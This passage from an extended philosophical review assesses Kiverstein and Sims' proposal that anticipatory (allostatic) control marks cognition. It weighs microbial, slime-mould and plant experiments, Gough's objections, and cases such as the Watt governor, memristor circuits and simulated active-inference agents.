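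Mitchell also points out that he measured whole cultures, not single cells. A one-third response could mean that every cell prepares a little, or that some cells prepare fully and others not at all. In the second case, the strategy would belong partly to the population, which fits poorly with a criterion that Kiverstein and Sims apply to individual organisms.

### How common is anticipation in microbes?

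Kiverstein and Sims write that allostatic control is found "everywhere in nature". The broadest search for anticipation gave little support to this. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a test of 203 pairs of growth conditions in the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis*. If the bacterium used condition A to anticipate condition B, then growing it in A should raise the activity of genes that it needs only in B. Only two pairs showed this pattern, and the stronger case probably wasn't anticipation. Growth on amino acids raised the activity of genes for taking in peptides, perhaps because the bacterium cannot tell the two apart.

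The search covered every available pair of conditions, whether or not one tends to follow the other in nature, so it was not a failed replication of the *E. coli* or yeast results. But it does show that a gene can be active before it is useful without this being anticipation. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* adds that crosstalk between regulatory systems is ubiquitous, partly because the proteins that control genes also bind to the wrong stretches of DNA. The case for anticipation in *E. coli* therefore depends heavily on the evolution experiments and the measured gains in growth. The literature is also small. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, which extended the search to seven carbon sources, counted only two earlier studies reporting anticipation in the species.

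Attempts to create a new link in the laboratory have had mixed results. Mitchell exposed *E. coli* to maltose and then to either heat or lactose, for 113 daily cycles, and found no sign that maltose had become a cue. The bacteria exposed to heat became more resistant to it whether or not maltose came first. *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) reports that yeast populations repeatedly exposed to caffeine and then a toxin evolved, within 50 to 150 generations, to prepare for the toxin when they sensed caffeine. The experiment selected against mutants with permanent resistance to the toxin. For Mitchell's bacteria, permanent resistance to heat was an easier solution, which may be why they evolved it instead of a response to maltose.

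### Slime mould and purslane

Slime mould is the only one of the four organisms in which an individual seems to learn what is coming. *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as a plasmodium, a large, crawling mass with many nuclei. Kiverstein and Sims describe an experiment in which Saigusa and colleagues (2008) kept plasmodia at 26 °C and 90 per cent humidity, where they crawled at a steady speed. Three times, an hour apart, the researchers gave them a pulse of cooler, drier air, at 23 °C and 60 per cent humidity, and the plasmodia slowed down. The researchers then stopped the pulses, but the plasmodia slowed down again at the times when further pulses would have come. After this response had faded, a single new pulse brought it back.

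A plasmodium responds to long dry spells by forming a tough resting body, which takes considerable energy. Kiverstein and Sims suggest that slowing down saves resources for this, and that the plasmodium is in effect choosing between continuing to forage and preparing for drought. They call this "one reasonable way" of seeing it. They cite no measurement showing that plasmodia that slow down early survive drought better, though Mitchell made that kind of comparison for his microbes.

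*From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* suggests a simpler account. It attributes slime moulds' problem-solving to changes in the rhythmic contractions that push protoplasm through their bodies. If an internal rhythm synchronised with the hourly pulses and continued for a few cycles after they stopped, the plasmodium would slow down when the next pulse was due without comparing anything. Kiverstein and Sims could still call such a rhythm a model, but the plasmodium would not be choosing between two policies.

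*Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* reports a similar effect in another single-celled organism. Amoebae exposed to periodic blue light, which they avoid, slowed down before the next exposure. This makes the slime mould result more likely to be genuine, but it is not a replication in the same species.

Purslane is a small plant that needs plenty of light. Leaves absorb red light and reflect far-red, so a low ratio of red to far-red is a sign of living neighbours. A rock or a dead plant dims all wavelengths alike. Kiverstein and Sims cite an experiment by Novoplansky, Cohen and Sachs (1990) in which each seedling stood inside a plastic rim only 2 cm high. One part of the rim was green, which lowered the ratio as a neighbouring seedling would, and the rest was grey. Wherever the researchers placed the green part, the seedlings grew away from it and towards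 the grey.

The rim was so low that it filtered the seedling's light only around sunrise and sunset. The seedlings had good light for most of the day, so it is not convincing that they were escaping present shade. Kiverstein and Sims conclude that the seedlings were growing away from a competitor that might shade them later, which seems a fair reading of what the response is for. The comparison with grey shows that the seedlings were responding to a specific cue, not to shade in general, but a plant that grew away from any low ratio of red to far-red would do the same. Kiverstein and Sims also mention pea plants, which Shemesh and colleagues found in 2010 to use information about their resources to guide growth for future conditions.

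### Inherited and learned anticipation

In the *E. coli* and yeast experiments, natural selection produced the link between the cue and what follows. No single bacterium had to experience warmth followed by low oxygen in order to respond. The link weakened under reversed conditions because some lineages outgrew others. Yitzhak Pilpel, who supervised Mitchell's thesis, draws the comparison with Pavlov's dogs in the Weizmann Institute's *Exploring the Physical World*: "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar." Selection probably produced the link in purslane too. A seedling detects where its neighbours are during its own lifetime, but nothing in the experiment gave it a chance to learn that green light comes before shade.

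Kiverstein and Sims recognise this in the case of *E. coli*, where they speak of learning over evolutionary timescales. They are less careful with yeast, writing that it becomes a model of its environment "over the course of its development". They also say in a note that all their examples show organisms literally becoming models of their environments during individual development, but only the slime mould experiment supports that. The distinction also affects how they can use the simulation, because its agents learn within a lifetime. The slime mould does too, but the bacteria and yeast in these experiments did not need to.

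None of this refutes the criterion on its weaker reading, which allows the learning to have happened across a lineage. On that reading, the *E. coli* and yeast results are good evidence, and the purslane result is reasonable evidence, that organisms without neurons act before a deviation occurs. The inherited responses don't support the stronger reading, on which the organism itself compares policies, because a fixed rule could produce them all.

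The experiments also cannot settle the dispute with Corcoran and colleagues, who cite the *E. coli* and yeast results themselves and accept that all living things may be allostatic. Useful evidence would test whether an organism can predict what different actions would bring about, which is the ability they require for cognition.

Psychologists test for something close to this in rats by changing the value of an outcome. A version for slime mould might teach a plasmodium that one route leads to protein and another to sugar. The experimenter would then feed it as much protein as it needs, away from both routes, and return it to the fork with no food present. A plasmodium that had only learned a habit should choose as before, while one that predicted where each route led should favour the sugar route. Only its first choice would count, because ordinary learning could produce the same preference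 after a few unrewarded trips. Another test would be whether an organism makes a detour to reach a cue that carries no food, and stops doing so once it has the information.

If slime moulds passed such tests, Corcoran and colleagues would have reason, by their own standard, to call them cognitive. If the moulds failed, Kiverstein and Sims could still fall back on the weaker reading. The remaining disagreement would be about where to draw the boundary of cognition, and more experiments of this kind would not resolve it.

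## Objections, and whether machines could meet the criterion

Even if Kiverstein and Sims are right that bacteria prepare for trouble before it arrives, one can still ask why this counts as cognition. In *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, the philosopher Joe Gough (2023) puts that question both to them and to Corcoran and colleagues, and describes their two criteria as "good answers to the wrong question".

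### Gough's reply

Kiverstein and Sims worry that a strict use of Morgan's canon leads psychologists to underestimate simple organisms. Gough answers that people can decline to call an organism cognitive without underestimating it. Someone might hold that only conscious information-seeking is cognitive, deny that bacteria are conscious, and still marvel at how they seek information. Similarly, someone who thinks life has to come from natural selection can deny that a sophisticated robot is alive without thinking less of what it can do. Gough seems right, because the charge of underestimation applies only to people who misjudge an organism's abilities. It doesn't apply to Corcoran and colleagues, who accept the *E. coli* and yeast results.

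Gough reports two replies from Kiverstein, who reviewed Gough's paper under his own name. Kiverstein said that many researchers take human cognition as the standard, which all other organisms then fail to meet, and that many also assume non-cognitive behaviour has to be rigid. Gough agrees that both groups are mistaken. But Kiverstein and Sims assume from the start that the human case is not the standard, so their argument cannot persuade anyone who thinks it is. And if non-cognitive behaviour can be flexible, a sceptic can say that the behaviour of bacteria is flexible but non-cognitive. Kiverstein might instead mean that all flexible behaviour should count as cognitive. Gough has some sympathy with that, but thinks it would make most of the 2021 paper irrelevant.

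Gough thinks the concept of cognition serves to pick out the subject matter of cognitive science. The founders of the field adopted the word "cognitive" largely to mark a contrast with behaviourism. At the time the word excluded emotion, although nobody wanted to exclude emotion from the new science. Gough therefore reads Kiverstein and Sims as proposing what cognitive scientists ought to study. The philosopher Fred Keijzer has also made a proposal of this kind. He wants them to study "cobolism", his word for the ways a living system uses structures, processes and external events to maintain its metabolism. On Gough's reading, allostasis is one of the most important forms of cobolism, and expected free energy is a formal description of it. Kiverstein confirmed the link to Keijzer in his review.

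Gough denies that cognitive science needs a target, even a provisional one. Physicists once took their subject to be matter that moves by contact, and the field matured partly by dropping that idea. Geologists took up the Moon's craters when they found they could analyse them with their methods for studying layers of rock. Cognitive scientists took up emotion and consciousness, and more recently allostasis, as their models improved. Nobody can know yet where cognitive science will end up. For now, Gough wants a characterisation of cognition imprecise enough to be shared by people who disagree about whether bacteria are cognitive, such as "adaptive information processing", an example he takes from Colin Allen. It should leave controversial cases looking controversial, whereas allostatic control and counterfactual inference each settle at once whether most living things are cognitive.

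Gough also argues that the free-energy principle cannot decide between the two criteria. Kiverstein and Sims describe their opponents' boundary as principled but unwarranted, and say the principle does not imply it. Gough sees no reason why Corcoran and colleagues could not say the same about allostatic control.

A defender of the criterion could answer that a provisional target may be useful even if the field later abandons it. Gough's examples show that the subject matter of a science changes, which Keijzer accepts. With a precise criterion, experimenters also know what to look for. Few people would run an experiment to find out whether yeast processes information adaptively, but it took careful work to show that yeast prepares for oxidative stress while it is still in the heat. However, Mitchell did that work without needing any criterion of cognition, which weakens this answer.

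A defender could also say that the question concerns the history of life, not the boundaries of an academic field. Gough anticipates this and answers that biologists can explain how allostatic control arose whether or not they call it cognition, and that the label adds nothing to the explanation. His answer seems stronger. It still leaves room for a more modest claim, which he is willing to read into the 2021 paper, that the free-energy principle gives cognitive scientists no reason to study only organisms capable of counterfactual reasoning.

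### Flames, stones and steam engines

A criterion that depends on anticipation also has to give sensible results for things that are not alive. In a note, Kiverstein and Sims consider candle flames, tornadoes and laser beams, which keep their form far from equilibrium through constant exchange with their surroundings. They exclude all three because such systems cannot "actively anticipate and accommodate external perturbations as organisms do". A flame, for example, responds to a draught only once it arrives. They allow in the same note that blood cells and fat cells may regulate themselves in advance, and leave them aside only because the paper is about whole organisms. They therefore exclude the flame because it does not anticipate, not because it isn't alive.

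Some of the principle's own developers doubt that cognition has a boundary. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel, Friston and colleagues (2023) conclude that the principle cannot separate living from non-living systems, because it covers human beings and, over a suitable timescale, stones. Kiverstein and Sims can accept this, since their criterion adds anticipation to the principle. But Ramstead and colleagues also reject any principled distinction between cognitive and non-cognitive systems. They compare belief in such a distinction to belief in an *élan vital*, a special force that animates living matter. That goes too far, because solids and liquids obey the same physical laws and there is still a real difference between them. Cognition could likewise be one way of organising ordinary physical processes.

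The Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed, is a harder case than a stone because it regulates something. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, the engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve, which slows the engine down. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, gave an active inference account of the governor. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) comments that the governor *is* a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, but does not *have* one. Kiverstein and Sims also say that an organism is a model of its niche. If a governor is a model as well, then being a model cannot distinguish a bacterium from a governor, and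 the distinction has to rest on anticipation alone.

The governor arguably anticipates danger, even though it responds only to the engine's present speed. Suppose the engine would burst at twice its normal speed. By closing the valve when the speed rises slightly above normal, the governor keeps the engine well within its safe range. Kiverstein and Sims make a similar point about thirst, which lets a person act before dehydration sets in. To exclude the governor, they could require a system to respond to one event as a sign of another, as *E. coli* responds to warmth as a sign that oxygen will fall.

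Other machines meet that requirement. Some heating systems have a thermometer outside the house and turn up the boiler when the outside air cools, before the rooms get cold. On the weaker reading of the criterion, which requires only a suitable rule, this is much like what the yeast does. But Sims adds that the organism or its lineage must have learned the rule, which a heating system has not.

However, a simple circuit can learn. Pershin, La Fontaine and Di Ventra, in *Memristive model of amoeba's learning* (2008), designed one that reproduces the slime mould's response to regular pulses of dry air. *Memory circuit elements* (2010), which Pershin and Di Ventra also worked on, describes how the circuit works. A coil and a capacitor pass energy back and forth at a natural frequency. A memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, is connected across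 the capacitor. If pulses arrive at close to the natural frequency, the voltage builds up until it crosses the memristor's threshold. The memristor then damps the oscillation less, so the circuit oscillates for longer after the pulses stop. *Memory models of adaptive behaviour* (2013) develops versions that match the observations more closely, but says that there are too few data to confirm or reject its assumptions about the organism.

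The circuit responds when the next pulse is due because of the pulses it has already received. The purslane experiment did not show this for seedlings. The pulses do the circuit no harm, though, whereas a long dry spell threatens a plasmodium. But an engineer could connect such a circuit to a robot working beside a furnace, so that the robot learned to slow down before each hourly blast of heat. The robot would then be acting to prevent an anticipated departure from its own working range. Kiverstein and Sims would have to accept that a very simple machine can have cognitive causes of behaviour, or explain why protecting a working range differs from staying alive. Their remark that an organism is concerned with its own survival suggests they would choose the second.

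### Is the principle a description or an idealisation?

However, they could not explain the difference by saying that the organism really has a generative model while the robot only behaves as if it had one, unless the free-energy principle describes real features of organisms. Critics accuse free-energy theorists of confusing the map with the territory, that is, of mistaking features of a scientist's model for features of the thing it represents. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that the system being modelled itself behaves like a map of its surroundings, so there are two models, the scientist's and the system's, and theorists are not confusing them. But they add that most things behave like maps at some level of description. Their reply therefore does not help to distinguish an organism from a robot.

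The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, by contrast, thinks the free-energy principle holds in an idealised model, and he does not mean this as a criticism. With Kiverstein and Ian Robertson, he has criticised what they call the "literalist fallacy", the mistake of assuming that the properties of a free-energy model must map literally onto the real system. Kirchhoff's *Response to Karl Friston* (2025) compares the principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, under which a ball that rolls down one side of a U-shaped cavity rises to the same height on the other side, whatever the cavity's shape. The law also holds in an idealised model, since friction and air resistance keep any real ball from quite reaching that height.

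We can still learn something true about bacteria from an idealised model, so this view is compatible with realism about how organisms are organised. It fits less well with the 2021 claim that generative models are "non-negotiable", because the generative model might be an idealisation, like the frictionless surface. Tagkopoulos and colleagues measured a change in gene activity while oxygen was still available, and that result stands whatever the status of the free-energy principle. The criterion is therefore more secure if stated in terms of anticipation than in terms of expected free energy.

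### Artificial agents

Kiverstein and Sims (2021) do not say whether machines could meet their criterion. They propose a mark of the cognitive for causes of behaviour in organisms, and they mention robots only to make Keijzer's point that sensorimotor coordination is hard to imitate.

In a later paper, *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese ask more directly how engineers could build an artificial agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They write that the information in a computer means something to its users but nothing to the computer. They think an agent needs autonomy and adaptivity to have goals of its own. An agent is autonomous if the processes that make it up keep one another going and would break down if they stopped doing so. It is adaptive if it can notice that it is approaching the edge of its viable range and turn back before reaching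 it. Adaptivity is very close to allostatic control, so they in effect require autonomy in addition to allostatic control. That would exclude the robot by the furnace, because its parts do not produce or renew one another.

Engineers have found it difficult to build machines that physically produce themselves. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore turn to Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2003 suggestion to build robots that acquire habits instead. Drinking coffee every morning, for example, strengthens the processes that lead a person to do it again, and the habit fades if they stop. A robot with a network of such habits would have something of its own to sustain, and could treat situations as good or bad for sustaining it. Kiverstein and colleagues call this sensorimotor autonomy.

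Another of their examples is smoking, which sustains itself while harming the smoker, so keeping a habit going is evidently a different aim from staying alive. A robot that anticipated threats to its habits would not meet the 2021 criterion on that basis alone, because the criterion concerns the conditions an organism needs to survive. Kiverstein and colleagues move towards a broader version by including patterns of behaviour, as well as bodily states, in the attracting set.

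Kiverstein and colleagues also distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam are an example of the mere kind. Each one's swing moves the beam and so affects the other, until they swing in time. A theorist can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion, but neither can change its relation to its surroundings. In adaptive active inference, a system selects actions that minimise expected free energy. Their main example of the adaptive kind is the simulated bacterium of Tschantz and colleagues, which they credit with "a minimal form of sensorimotor agency".

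The simulated bacterium compares policies by design, but nobody has shown that real bacteria do. This is awkward for the 2021 criterion because its stronger reading, taken by itself, would give the program a better claim to being cognitive than the real bacterium.

Kiverstein and colleagues, however, leave open whether the program has autonomy or only models it, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. The program has no body and does not maintain itself by exchanging matter or energy with its surroundings. In most active inference models, the programmer also fixes the range of policies in advance, so the agent never has to work out which of countless possible actions are relevant. Kiverstein and colleagues also mention Froese and Taguchi's argument that meaning can make no difference to an agent in a fully deterministic simulation, because the dynamics already settle what it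 will do. This argument seems to prove too much, since it would also rule out meaning for organisms if the physical world were deterministic.

*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes a simulated agent with an artificial physiology, in an environment that changes partly at random. Unlike the simulated bacterium, this agent has internal conditions to regulate. But they are quantities in a program, and no body falls apart if they leave their range. If cognition requires a body that maintains itself, adding detail to the simulation will not provide one. Otherwise, some fairly simple programs may already qualify as cognitive.

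### Organisms that produce themselves

Kathryn Nave argues in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), that the free-energy principle cannot capture this kind of self-maintenance. She says the principle reduces autonomy to stability under disturbance, which "pendulums and people alike" can have, so it cannot distinguish a homeostatic mechanism from an agent that produces itself. One can identify a machine with a fixed set of parts and rules, but an organism must constantly replace its material to survive, and its possible behaviours change in ways that nobody could list beforehand. For Nave, a system has its own existence as a goal only if it must keep finding energy to rebuild itself. An animal dies if it stops eating, whereas a robot remains a robot even after a year switched off.

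Requiring anticipation does not answer this objection, because the heating system anticipates too. Nave makes a related criticism about Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries that separate a system's internal states from external ones. She argues that a modeller can draw such a boundary only after working out how the organism is organised. In response, Kiverstein and colleagues suggest giving each process in the organism its own blanket, so that the activity of each keeps the others in the states they need. This may describe how the processes depend on one another, but it does not obviously explain why they do. Kiverstein and colleagues present the idea informally and leave the mathematics to later work.

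In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) object to the principle's assumption of a steady state, in which the probability of finding the system in each state stays constant. They work in the enactive tradition, which sees organisms as making sense of their surroundings through a continuing history of activity. They argue that the variables needed to describe an organism, and the laws that govern its behaviour, can change over that history. One of their examples is metamorphosis, since a caterpillar that only returned to the states typical of caterpillars would never become a butterfly. Their objection is to the current principle, and they say they have not proved that a later version could not accommodate such changes.

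Kiverstein and colleagues answer that a system which balances exploring against exploiting what it knows can move between patterns of activity without settling into any of them, so its history can shape what it does. They add that the steady state is an idealisation from which real organisms can temporarily depart. The answer is plausible for learning and habit, although they say they know of no formal models yet. It is less convincing for metamorphosis. Kiverstein and Sims could define the attracting set over the whole life cycle, but a biologist would then need to know that cycle before deciding which changes the animal should avoid.

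Both objections make it doubtful that free energy can explain why an organism's anticipation serves the organism itself, whereas a heating system's serves the people in the house. Neither shows that bacteria fail to anticipate. Kiverstein and Sims could add self-production as a separate condition. The heating system and the simulated bacterium would then both fail, because neither has to act to keep existing.
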